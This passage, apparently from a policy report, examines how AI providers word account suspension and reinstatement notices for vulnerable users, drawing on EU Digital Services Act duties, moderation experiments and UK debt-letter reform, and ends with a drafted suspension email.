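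A company might write: "On 3 March our filter wrongly marked your bread recipe as instructions for making a weapon, and we suspended your account because of it. We are sorry. We have restored your account and your subscription, and refunded a week's payment." This message apologises fully for the suspension. Its first sentence admits the error and limits the admission to that error, so it is harder to quote one without the other. It also gives the user a cause unrelated to whether any of their ideas are true.

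The email could still go wrong in several ways. A user with persecutory beliefs may think the filter is a cover story. Suppose, as in the earlier example, they are 80% sure they have made a discovery that is being suppressed. If they think they would get this explanation 80% of the time if they were right and 60% if they were wrong, the email would raise their confidence to 84%. That is lower than the 92% that followed the vague apology, but still an increase. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

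Other users may find the apology too narrow. NIPSO's *Guidance on issuing an apology* (2019), from Northern Ireland's public services ombudsman, says that an apology is only partial if it fails to acknowledge the complainant's whole experience. If the company also ignored two emails and rejected a valid appeal, its apology should name those errors as well as the filter. The apology is limited to what the company did, and it would be dishonest to use that limit to hide some of its errors.

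A list of things the apology does not cover would sound legalistic, and a user who has never mentioned a discovery would be baffled to read that the company takes no position on one. Such disclaimers are often unnecessary if the apology describes the error clearly. If the user has asked the company to confirm a discovery, one sentence explaining that the review didn't assess it should be enough.

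Lawyers may object to the admission itself. In New South Wales, the Civil Liability Act stops people from using an apology as proof of fault in many civil cases, but companies elsewhere can't assume they have that protection. Even in New South Wales, a court may admit the facts stated in an apology as evidence. The NSW Ombudsman cites a case in which someone had said "I'm so sorry, I didn't see you", and the court admitted the words "I didn't see you".

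The company also has to know what went wrong before it apologizes. If it blames a filter and later finds that an employee made the decision, its correction will look like an admission that it lied. The NSW Ombudsman's *Apologies* (2009) warns that a second apology is unlikely to work if the first one failed. While the cause is still uncertain, the company can restore access, say that it is checking why the suspension happened, and give a date for its answer.

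## Platform notices: what rules require and what experiments show

A company can't apologize for a specific error without telling the user what it thought they had done. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires many online services to give users this information. Its general rules have applied since February 2024, and they give users a right to a statement of reasons, which explains why a platform restricted their content or account.

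### What the company must explain

Article 17 of the DSA covers hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service must give a user a statement of reasons if it considers their content illegal or against its terms and therefore removes, hides or demotes it, restricts their payments, or suspends or terminates their account or access. The statement must arrive no later than the restriction. The service doesn't have to provide one if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if the content was mass deceptive advertising, or if it was obeying an official order to remove illegal content.

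The article lists six things the statement must contain, and few current notices seem to contain them all. The table compares the list with a deactivation email that a user quoted on OpenAI's developer forum, in *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025). The law protects only people in the EU, so it may not have applied to this user.

| Article 17 requires | The email of December 2025, as quoted |
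|---|---|
| What the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long | Access ends "immediately", with no duration |
| The facts relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the user | Unspecified "activity" |
| Any use of automated tools | Nothing |
| If the content is allegedly illegal, which law it breaks and why | Not applicable, since OpenAI alleged no crime |
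| If it breaks the company's terms, which term and why | "Our policies" |
| How to challenge the decision | Nothing |

The statement must also be as precise as reasonably possible and clear enough for the user to contest the decision. Naming a category such as "Cyber Abuse" would improve on this email, but the user would still not know which conversation OpenAI objected to or why.

A warning that restricts nothing isn't on the Article 17 list. But according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service in its EU data, so its suspension figures can't be read as the number of people it locked out.

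### What an appeal requires

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain electronically and for free. It applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' content to the public, though most small companies are exempt. The platform must handle complaints promptly and not arbitrarily, and must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so software can't decide complaints alone.

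The user is also entitled to a reasoned decision and to information about other ways to pursue the dispute. The refusal OpenAI used in August 2025 gave no reason, and the company was still using much the same one in July 2026.

The rules cover reinstatement less well. Article 17 applies when a company imposes a restriction, so a company that discovers its own mistake and restores the account doesn't have to give a statement of reasons. If it restores the account because the user complained, Article 20 requires a reasoned decision but doesn't specify how much reasoning a successful complainant should get. Most people who get their account back won't demand more, but a user who has to guess which of their claims the company accepted may need the explanation more than someone whose appeal failed.

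Article 23 of the DSA also requires a platform to stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, but only for a reasonable period and after warning them. The warning resembles the NSW Ombudsman's advice to tell people in advance when the office will stop replying. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* warns users more vaguely that misuse of the complaints process "may also result in action". Someone with a persecutory delusion who has already appealed four times could easily take that as a threat.

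### How far the law covers chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

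The designation doesn't determine what OpenAI must write in a suspension email. Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA cover hosting services and online platforms, which the law treats separately from search engines. A service can fall into more than one category, so whether each duty applies depends on what ChatGPT is doing for the user.

In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web and that its status under the DSA is still undecided. They think there is a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI might have to consider whether its enforcement messages harm vulnerable users, though nobody has yet established that the duty extends that far.

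Storing a user's conversations looks like hosting, which would make Article 17 apply. Article 20 applies less clearly because private conversations aren't published. But users can also share conversations by link and publish custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in a store. A suspension cuts off these public features along with the private ones.

OpenAI seems to accept at least some of these duties. Its 2025 EU report covers the ordinary chat interface as well as search, and OpenAI writes there that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It doesn't specify in the cover letter which decisions. The EU rules would not have helped the man in *Doe v. OpenAI*, because he lives in California.

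Users in the EU can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts, such as the Appeals Centre. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the underlying content in the vast majority of suspension cases. This is a serious obstacle to independent review because the reviewer may not see what the user wrote.

### The main voluntary standard

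The Santa Clara Principles, which a group of civil society organizations and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021, go further than the DSA in some respects. Under the 2018 version, companies should identify the content, for example with a link or an excerpt, and name the specific rule it broke. They should also explain how to appeal and how they detected the content, including whether another user, a government or an automated system flagged it. The notice should remain available to users who have lost their accounts.

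The principles call for appeals to be reviewed by a person or panel that took no part in the first decision. The user should be able to add information and receive enough reasoning to understand the outcome. Google, Apple, Reddit and others endorsed the original principles, but nobody can enforce them.

The principles were designed for social media, where an excerpt is usually something the user chose to publish. An excerpt from a chatbot conversation might be a confession or a medical worry that the user assumed nobody would read. Most users would probably still prefer to know what the company objected to, but quoting a private conversation to someone who believes the company is watching them could seem to confirm that belief.

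### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

OpenAI's pages differ on whether users will get a reason. In May 2026 it wrote that it "may notify" users with details and reasons. In November its help page on warnings, suspensions and closures was firmer, and OpenAI told users whose accounts it had closed that the reason was in the notice they had received. The emails that users quote also vary. Some name a category, such as "Cyber Abuse" or, in August 2025, "Mass Casualty Weapons", but the December 2025 email named none. None of the notices quoted here identifies a particular conversation.

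The November page does improve the appeal itself. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI asked users for any relevant context about how they had used the service. It now asks for relevant information about account activity and why the user thinks the decision was a mistake. This is closer to what a reviewer needs, but users still have plenty of room to present a grand theory.

It is less clear who reads the appeal. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that an automated system sent warnings and that a human agent reviewed appeals against terminations. In the cover letter for 2025, it said only that human oversight supplements the automated systems. OpenAI doesn't promise in either document that appeals will be reviewed by someone who wasn't involved in the original decision, as the Santa Clara Principles recommend.

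Anthropic's help page lists general grounds for bans, but it doesn't tell a particular user which one applied. After several mass bans in 2026, users received an appeal form but no specific explanation, according to Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic does publish a table showing how many appeals succeed. No AI Lockout, a website that collects information about account bans, found no comparable table from OpenAI.

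Google makes the clearest promise to give users a reason. In its *Terms of Service* (2024), it promises to give advance notice when possible, describe the reason for its action and let the user address the problem. It makes exceptions, such as when notice could harm someone or compromise an investigation. It does not promise to show the user the evidence.

Mental health is largely absent from these pages. OpenAI doesn't mention it on its main page about warnings and suspensions, although it links to separate guidance on suspensions over concerns about violence. The grounds Anthropic lists don't include it, and Google's terms don't discuss it. *Our commitment to community safety* describes how OpenAI uses mental health and behavioral experts to assess difficult cases of possible violence. These experts help decide whether to call the police, but OpenAI doesn't mention having them help write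 messages to the user.

Privacy law limits how far a company can infer illness from a person's chats, but a company can ask a clinician to check a template without inferring anything about the people who will receive it.

### The same apology, sent to a security researcher

In October 2026 OpenAI banned a security researcher who posts as log4j after the researcher used its services to analyze the software on their own Samsung television. The fullest account is iFeng's Chinese article *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The researcher published the television work two days before reporting the ban on 23 October. OpenAI gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason, and the researcher also lost access to about $500 of credit.

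OpenAI restored the account on 3 November, and the researcher posted a screenshot of its email. According to iFeng, OpenAI wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the researcher's access, apologized, and promised uninterrupted use of its services. The man in *Doe v. OpenAI* had received almost the same message 14 months earlier. This comparison relies on iFeng's partly translated account of the screenshot, which may obscure small differences in wording.

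The template suited the researcher fairly well. They knew what they had been doing when the ban arrived and could connect it with the category OpenAI had named. They argued that analyzing their own television wasn't cyber abuse. OpenAI more or less conceded this when it admitted that the suspension was wrong, and the researcher had no larger claim that depended on the answer.

A vague email was good enough for them because they also had an explanation from outside it. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, had posted that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by taking it apart. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, quotes him (Koebler, 2026).

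The man in the Doe case had no such post to read, and the category OpenAI named must have baffled him. Unlike the researcher, he also had a larger claim, that he had made a medical discovery. Nothing in the template ruled out reading the apology as support for that claim, though his replies don't show that he read it that way.

Other people also read too much into the researcher's email. iFeng acknowledges that OpenAI mentioned neither reverse engineering nor a policy change, yet concludes, partly from Gogineni's post, that OpenAI had officially approved all reverse engineering without malicious intent. A week after the reinstatement, Koebler described the ban without mentioning that OpenAI had reversed it, and argued that AI companies were protecting other large corporations from their customers. The two journalists drew opposite conclusions from the same case without being delusional.

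### Theories about unexplained bans

Researchers call the explanations users invent for hidden systems "folk theories". For *Censored, suspended, shadowbanned* (2018), Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation on social media. Without a clear explanation of what had happened, they developed their own. Some blamed other users for reporting them, and others suspected political bias.

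ChatGPT users do the same. The person who received the December 2025 email had just tried to verify their identity, and the verification page had crashed, so they concluded that the deactivation was a system error. They may have been right, but OpenAI gave them no way to tell a crash from a rule violation, so they had only the order of events to go on.

A cybersecurity recruiter noticed that OpenAI had rejected their appeal with a sentence other users had quoted from unrelated cases. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter inferred that no human had reviewed the case. The inference is weak, because an employee can read an appeal carefully and then send standard wording. But users would receive the same sentence either way, and they have no other evidence of whether someone read their appeal.

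Another user built a more elaborate theory. In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a doctoral student researching language model security quotes an email in which OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly issued a warning", but the account stayed locked. The student, who described themselves as "officially declared innocent", concluded that a human specialist had cleared them, that an automated "final decision" had overridden the specialist, and that the system was now discarding their emails.

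OpenAI had withdrawn a warning, but the deactivation may simply have been a separate decision that nobody had reviewed. On its November 2026 help page, the company tells people who receive separate notices about a suspension and another action to use the appeal link for the decision they want reviewed. If the two decisions were separate, one more sentence would have prevented most of the theory: "This email concerns the warning only, and your account is still deactivated."

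According to *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI told a business user in July 2026 that it had deactivated their account in error and would restore access, but it didn't. Two days later it wrote that it was upholding a "warning", although the user couldn't log in. These details come from the user, and OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed them. A well person would struggle to reconcile the two emails, and someone who already expected deception could take them as evidence of it.

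Theories about the cause spread faster when many people lose their accounts at once. On 8 November 2026, users reported a wave of ChatGPT deactivations, mostly without an email beforehand. Sina reports that they suspected shared payment cards, cheap foreign subscriptions, limits on accounts per device, and links to other banned accounts. OpenAI's support account replied that it couldn't handle appeals in public and directed people to the appeal form, without explaining the bans. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since a full explanation could help people who resell accounts avoid detection, but other users were left to guess why they had been banned.

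Some folk theories are partly true, so flat denial is risky. For *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"*, Kelley Cotter (2021) interviewed 17 Instagram influencers about shadowbanning, the suspected practice of hiding a user's posts without telling them. Cotter argues that platforms can use their authority over their own systems to make users doubt things they have correctly noticed. A provider therefore shouldn't treat a theory about hidden moderation as a sign of psychosis. It also shouldn't deny one in a template unless it has confirmed that the denial is true for every recipient.

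### Experiments on wording

Researchers have tested whether explanations and warnings change what users do. The largest study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removed post had lower odds of having a later post removed than users who received none. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators.

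Moderators decided when to explain, so this was not a randomized trial, and they may have explained more often to people who seemed willing to learn. The result on bots is still useful for a company that sends millions of notices, because it suggests that for ordinary rule-breaking, whether a notice gives a reason may matter more than who sends it.

A companion survey by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), asked 907 Reddit users about a removal a few hours after it happened. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why the moderators had removed the post. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

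*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment with about 4,300 Twitter users who had used hateful language and followed an account that Twitter had recently suspended. The researchers posted public warnings to some of them, noting the suspension and saying that hateful language could get them suspended too. Some warnings stressed what the user would lose, and others tried to sound legitimate by acknowledging the user's right to free expression.

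A single warning reduced the share of hateful tweets by up to about 10% over the following week, and more respectful versions reduced it by up to 15% to 20%. The researchers are more confident that warnings work in the short term than that one wording works better than another. Such a warning would alarm someone with a persecutory delusion, because a stranger has noticed whom they follow, linked them to a suspended account and told them they could be suspended too.

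Respect also matters in procedural justice, the theory that people follow rules more willingly when they think the authority has treated them fairly. In *Social media governance*, Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021) found that users who thought a platform had enforced its rules on them fairly were less likely to break them again. However, perceived fairness is hard to separate from temperament, because people who generally trust institutions may both rate the process as fair and behave better afterwards.

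More recent trials have tested messages shown before a violation. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) tested a prompt that asked randomly selected Twitter users to reconsider when they were about to post something offensive. Users who could receive the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a Reddit tool that warns people while they are writing a post that may break a community's rules. In a 63-day trial with 97,616 people in 33 communities, the tool increased the number of posts that stayed up. A chatbot company could similarly explain a limit during the conversation, while the user still remembers what they typed. That might prevent some suspensions, but it doesn't help with wording the notices for those that remain.

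In a less encouraging experiment, *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways of letting people appeal an automated moderation decision. None made participants consider the decision fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. Participants used their appeals to object to the decision, to automation and to moderation itself. The right to appeal is still worth having, but an appeal form won't necessarily calm users down.

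### Is more explanation better for someone with a delusion?

These studies measured later violations, perceived fairness or trust. None measured whether a message made someone more certain of a delusion, and none tested a reinstatement message.

A message could also have made every user with possible signs of psychosis or mania worse without visibly changing the average result, because the experiments would have included so few of them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show such signs. If the same rate applied to Twitter and Reddit, the suspension-warning experiment would have included about three such people across all its groups, and the Reddit trial about 68.

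The case for explaining more to these users is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. A specific, ordinary cause, like an apology for one named error, gives readers an alternative to the explanation they already have. The doctoral student's theory, for example, would have had little support if OpenAI had explained which decision it was withdrawing.

More explanation can also do harm, depending on what the company adds. Telling users that an automated system flagged one conversation on 27 August helps those who want to appeal. Quoting the conversation also helps them, but it is more vivid evidence that somebody is reading. A long argument about why the text broke the rule gives users who are defending a belief more points to dispute, much as the patients in Rome defended their beliefs when psychiatrists questioned them.

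The legal duties allow a company to state the rule, the date of the conversation, the reason and the use of automation in a few plain sentences, and let the user open the flagged passage through a secure link. Frightened users then wouldn't find their own words quoted in the first email they open, and anyone preparing an appeal would still have the same information. No published trial seems to have compared this approach with quoting the passage in the email.

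## Debt letters and the duty to test messages on vulnerable customers

The platform experiments measured whether people broke the rules again or thought a decision was fair, but not whether a notice frightened them. The UK government rewrote a standard debt notice in 2020 to make it less frightening, after a mental health charity argued that lenders' letters were helping to make people in debt suicidal.

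Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender must send a default notice before taking steps such as demanding early repayment from a borrower who has broken the agreement. Regulations dating from 1983 set much of the wording. Sixty firms told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders, that they had sent about 4.1 million default notices in a year, according to its *Review of retained provisions of the Consumer Credit Act* (2019).

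### The evidence against the letters

*A Silent Killer* (Bond and Holkar, 2018), a report by the charity Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, used a 2014 survey of more than 7,500 people in England. People were in problem debt if they were seriously behind on bills or credit payments, or if a utility company had cut them off. Of these people, 13% had thought about suicide in the past year, compared with 4% of everyone else, and about 3% had attempted it, compared with 0.8%. After the researchers controlled for age, gender, employment and traumatic events, people in problem debt still had about 1.8 times the odds of suicidal thoughts.

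The charity estimated from this survey that more than 100,000 people in problem debt attempt suicide in England each year. It made that figure the headline of its campaign, but the figure doesn't measure how much the letters contribute to these attempts.

The evidence about letters came mainly from 205 people with personal or professional experience of suicidality who answered an open call. One described getting up to fifteen calls a day while the postman delivered more letters with more threats. People badly frightened by the letters had more reason to respond, so the answers show that debt collection can cause serious distress but not how often it does.

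Bond and Holkar also suggested that the letters did harm because lenders often put the threat first and the sources of help further down, and frightened readers stopped before they reached the help. The researchers recommended putting the help at the top. They also pointed out that each lender sees only its own letters, while the average client of StepChange, a debt charity, had 5.8 unsecured debts. A single AI company can cause a similar build-up of messages by sending separate emails about a warning, a suspension and an appeal.

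### Capitals out, warning kept

The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a charity, launched its campaign on debt letters with *More than 100,000 people in problem debt attempt suicide each year* (2018), which reproduced the old wording. The government replaced that wording through *The Consumer Credit (Enforcement, Default and Termination Notices) (Coronavirus) (Amendment) Regulations 2020*.

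| Purpose | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "THE FURTHER ACTION SET OUT BELOW MAY BE TAKEN AGAINST YOU" | "the further action set out below may be taken against you" |
| Where to get help | "CONTACT A SOLICITOR, YOUR LOCAL TRADING STANDARDS DEPARTMENT OR YOUR NEAREST CITIZENS\` ADVICE BUREAU" | "The Government's Money Advice Service can help you find free debt advice" |

The main warning is no longer in capitals, but its wording is the same. That is defensible, because the lender really may take action and a gentler sentence could mislead the borrower. The advice on getting help changed more, and no longer starts by referring someone who can't pay their debts to a lawyer.

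According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Consumer Credit (Enforcement, Default and Termination Notices) (Coronavirus)* (2020), the old rules required some of the text to be prominent, and lenders commonly used capitals for this, although the rules did not strictly require them. The government banned capitals for emphasis, removed or explained legal terms such as "surety" (typically a guarantor), and changed the order of some passages.

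Whatever the tone of a default notice, the lender must identify the term that the borrower has allegedly broken and explain how they broke it. If the borrower can put it right, the lender must also say what to do, allow at least 14 days, and promise not to take the threatened action if the borrower does it in time. A borrower who gets a harshly worded default notice therefore learns more about what they have allegedly done than the man in *Doe v. OpenAI* learned from his suspension email.

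### Did the new wording help?

Nobody tested the new wording on borrowers before it became law. HM Treasury consulted lenders, charities and the FCA informally. Some of them pointed out the lack of consumer testing but recognized that testing would delay the change. Hurrying was reasonable during the pandemic, since removing block capitals was unlikely to hurt anyone.

But HM Treasury overstated the evidence when it wrote that the charity had "found" that changing letters would make a difference to people's mental health. Bond and Holkar had recommended the change and given good reasons for it, but they hadn't compared one letter with another.

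The Treasury promised to carry out an internal review within 12 months, asking stakeholders whether consumers understood the notices better and whether lenders could make the changes. It is unclear whether the Treasury published the results, or whether anyone else measured borrowers' distress before and after the change.

Later surveys can't fill the gap. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *Mental Health charity calls on Government to stop lenders bombarding people* (2023) reports that 2.5 million people felt harassed by creditors' calls, texts and messages. Half of people behind on bills said rising costs had given them suicidal thoughts or feelings in the previous 20 months. This is far above the 13% in the earlier survey, but the question was different, the period was longer and prices had risen sharply. The harassment complaints do show a limit of the 2020 reform, which changed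 the wording of some notices but not how often lenders contacted people.

Default notices tell borrowers that they can ask a court for more time to pay. Before the reform, the 60 firms told the FCA that they had sent 4.3 million default and related notices in a year, and they reported 20 cases in which the borrower applied. This suggests that a correct sentence can achieve very little. Some borrowers probably agreed a plan with the lender instead, and others may have been afraid of going to court. When the Treasury consulted on the new wording, some stakeholders wanted to drop the sentence because so few people used the right, but others wanted to keep it, and it stayed.

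Many borrowers may not have read that far. In a survey for the same review, 55% of people who remembered getting a letter about missed payments said they read it in full, and 13% threw it away unread. But only about 33 people answered that question, so the 13% is about four people.

### From fixed wording to a duty to test

The FCA now relies less on fixed wording and more on asking firms to test whether their own wording works. It published guidance on vulnerable customers in 2021 and introduced the Consumer Duty, a set of binding rules for financial firms, in 2023. The FCA considers four sources of vulnerability: poor health (such as psychosis), negative life events (such as the recent death of a husband), low resilience and low capability.

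The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) summarizes firms' duties. Firms must write communications that the intended customers are likely to understand. Where appropriate, they must test a communication before sending it, then monitor whether it works and fix it if it leads to poor outcomes. They should also act if one group of customers is doing worse than another, a difference that an average across all customers could hide.

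The government wants to go further in this direction. *Reform of the Consumer Credit Act 1974* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes a plan to repeal most of the Act's disclosure requirements, including those for default notices, and let the FCA decide what should replace them. The bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords in summer 2026, according to TLT's *Consumer Credit Act 1974 CCA reform summer recap* (2026).

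Many firms apparently don't carry out their duty to test. In the FCA's voluntary survey of 725 firms, only 29% said they tested how a product or service affected vulnerable customers. The FCA also looked closely at how 29 firms monitored outcomes for these customers, and most couldn't show that they did this effectively.

A year later, the FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), which drew on a survey of 38 firms, found that testing was often superficial, done once or badly documented. Several firms treated a lack of complaints as evidence that customers understood their messages. The FCA rejects this, and AI companies should too, because a user terrified by a suspension email may never appeal and would then look like someone who had no problem with it.

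The better examples of testing are quite simple. One firm tested its messages on vulnerable customers and redrafted them until the customers could recall at least 80% of the key points. A smaller firm tested its arrears letters and a webpage on three to five customers every fortnight, mostly by phone.

However, recall is the wrong measure of how a delusional reader interprets a message. Two days after getting his account back, the man in *Doe v. OpenAI* still remembered exactly what OpenAI had accused him of, so he would easily have passed a recall test. A company also has to ask readers why they think they got the message and what they think it means about them.

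### One careful message or a special one

A provider could write one careful message for everyone or a special message for users it believes are unwell. Bond and Holkar argue for changing the most stressful parts of debt collection for all customers, because many people at risk won't tell the company and won't fit a risk profile.

FCA research found that only four in ten vulnerable consumers had told any of their financial firms about their circumstances. In an earlier FCA survey, 24% of portfolio managers with retail clients had not identified any vulnerable customers. AI companies should expect even less disclosure from people with delusions, since someone who is certain they have made a great discovery doesn't usually report it as a symptom.

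Detection software would find some of these users, but the hypothetical detector described earlier wrongly flagged about 16 people for each person it flagged correctly. A special message would be worth sending only if it helped one deluded user more than it harmed the 16 others combined. A novelist flagged by mistake might get an unexplained email about mental health. Worse, a reviewer who saw the flag might dismiss a valid appeal as a symptom, much as the Finnish authorities dismissed the salesman who reported tax evasion.

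A correct label can also do harm. In the Marburg experiment, participants often took offense when the clinician attributed their imagined belief to a mental illness. A user with a persecutory delusion would also be alarmed to learn, correctly, that the company had been assessing their mental state.

If only some suspension emails included a crisis line number, users who compared their emails on a forum would work out why. Putting the number in every email would avoid this, but it would puzzle someone who lost their account over a location rule. Lenders have an easier choice because debt advice is relevant to almost everyone who gets a debt letter. An AI company could instead tell every suspended user how to reach a person if losing access has caused a serious problem.

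A special message can address a man's specific question, such as whether the company killed his AI girlfriend, and a general template can't. But the company can answer that question without deciding whether he is ill, as long as it would give a journalist the same answer.

Detection is also safer for deciding who replies than what the reply says. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) describes a firm whose chatbot looks for keywords that may indicate vulnerability and sends those cases to the right team as a priority. If the software flags a customer wrongly, the firm loses some staff time and the customer gets a faster answer. Allan Brooks, who had to write several emails before a person replied, might have reached someone sooner with such a system.

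### When a guess becomes health data

European data protection law makes a special message harder to justify. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing sensitive data, including information about a person's physical or mental health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this ban also covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, and in 2023, in a case about Meta, that it applies whether or not the information is correct. A label such as "possible psychosis" would therefore probably count as health data even if the user was well.

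The exceptions don't fit this purpose well. A company can ask for explicit consent, but asking to check someone's chats for signs of psychosis before choosing which email to send would alarm them more than most suspension notices would. Another exception, which protects the vital interests of people physically or legally unable to consent, might apply in an emergency but hardly to choosing a message template.

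National law can also allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has provisions for safeguarding people at risk and protecting their economic well-being. These may help a bank that notices a confused customer emptying their savings. It is much less clear that they would let an AI company label users to adjust the tone of its emails.

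The label might not stay secret either, because people generally have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A user who suspected surveillance could request their file, find "possible psychosis" in it and have written proof that the company had been assessing them.

These rules still apply if the company uses detection only to route messages, because it is still inferring something about the user's health. It could reduce the problem by looking for signs any reader would consider urgent, such as a threat or the words "life or death", without recording a guess about the cause. Sending everyone the same carefully worded template requires no inference.

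Bond and Holkar wanted lenders to use customer data to find people at risk and offer them help early. But they warned that firms could use the same analysis to mistreat vulnerable people, and that messages based on personal data could feel like harassment. They asked regulators to explore the ethics and outline best practice.

### Where a suspension differs from a debt

A borrower who receives a debt letter can, at least in principle, pay, negotiate or ask a court for more time. A suspended user can often only appeal and wait, so moving the helpful part to the top of the email achieves less than it does in a debt letter. For minor violations, a provider could follow the default notice more closely by naming the problem and giving the user time to fix it before suspending them.

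The debt in a default notice is also usually real, though lenders make mistakes. A flag on an account is a judgment about what someone meant, often made by software, and the provider may have to withdraw it the next day. A suspension notice should therefore acknowledge the possibility of error more than a debt letter does.

Debt letters and AI providers' messages also do harm in different ways. Bond and Holkar were mainly worried about fear, shame and hopelessness, which a warmer letter may well relieve. A warm message is riskier for a user with a grandiose delusion, who may treasure it as proof that the belief is true, as some petitioners did with politicians' polite form letters.

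Debt letters mostly endanger the person who reads them, while a suspension may be meant to protect someone else. An overly gentle debt letter may delay repayment, but if a suspension email is so gentle that the user doesn't realize they were suspended for making threats, the danger falls on the person they threatened, who will probably never see the email.

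## Rewriting the August 2025 emails: a worked example

The emails below are new versions of the ones OpenAI sent to the man in *Doe v. OpenAI*. They are illustrations that nobody has tested on users and no clinician has approved. What triggered the flag on his account isn't public, so the details of the flagged conversation are invented. A company using drafts like these should delete any sentence that isn't true of the case at hand, however reassuring it sounds.

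Reviewers of an appeal may find that the flag was right, that it was wrong and nothing else in the account is worrying, or that it was wrong or unproven but the user seems deluded or dangerous to someone. The right answer to the appeal depends on which they find. OpenAI has to send the suspension notice and acknowledge the appeal before it knows, so those two emails have to suit all three cases.

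### The suspension notice

> Subject: We have suspended your ChatGPT account while we check a conversation
>
> Our automated system marked your conversation of 27 August as possibly breaking our rule on weapons development. Nobody has read it yet, and the system makes mistakes. We have suspended your account until a reviewer has checked it.
>
> You can see the marked passage and the rule through this secure link. If we have misunderstood the conversation, you can appeal once through the same link and tell us what you meant.
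>
> We will email you our decision by 5 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, 2 September, whether or not you appeal. We have kept your conversations, and we won't charge you for the days you miss. If losing access has caused a serious problem, you can reply to this email and a person will read your message.

The original notice presented "ongoing activity" as an established fact. The rewrite describes a possible violation in a single dated conversation, which gives the user something to check and a reason for the notice other than his discovery. It links to the conversation instead of quoting it, so that a frightened user doesn't see his own words in the email. It asks only what he meant, so that he doesn't send his 215 scientific papers. It also warns him that he has only one appeal, because someone who doesn't know this may send two angry lines and lose the chance to explain.

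The deadline allows for a weekend and a US public holiday on 1 September. A promise to reply within two days would have sounded kinder, but OpenAI might have broken it.

Some users fear that a company will erase a chatbot they believe is alive, so it helps to tell them that their conversations still exist. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, banned users can still log in to export their data or delete their account, though Anthropic may limit exports depending on the violation.

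A company that promised human review of every suspension would need a large staff to keep that promise. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 650 people reviewing for eight hours a day. Many of those accounts were probably spam or fraud, and a company could have a person review suspensions without an appeal only in its most serious categories. In other cases it should write that software made the decision and that a person will review it if the user appeals, provided this is true.

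No notice will suit every reader. Psychiatric Times (2025) mentions a man who became convinced that he was in a "digital jail" run by OpenAI. He might see a suspension as his release and the return of his account as being jailed again.

### What to call the rule

In August 2025 OpenAI named the category as "Mass Casualty Weapons", an alarming label that the user had no way of looking up. Moghaddas writes that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed this classifier, and that it appears nowhere in the company's policies or safety documents. Such a label is a poor choice for a message to someone who already suspects hidden enemies.

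OpenAI has also tried broader wording. In June 2026 it listed "Violence and self-harm" among the common reasons for closing accounts. This is less frightening, but it covers both a bomb recipe and a suicidal person's message, so a user who received it would have to guess which the company meant. The email quoted in *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* named no category, so the user could imagine any reason.

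The draft uses "weapons development", a phrase from OpenAI's public summary of what its policies may prohibit. The phrase is unpleasant to read about yourself, but it is accurate, and the user can find the rule it refers to. The draft also includes the words "possibly" and "makes mistakes" alongside it. The user couldn't answer a serious accusation if the message hid it to spare his feelings.

A real objection to showing the passage is that someone trying to build a weapon would learn what the software detects. In weapons cases, OpenAI could withhold the passage and tell the user that it did so for security reasons. A suspicious reader won't like that, but he is better off being told that something is missing than finding out later.

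### The acknowledgment

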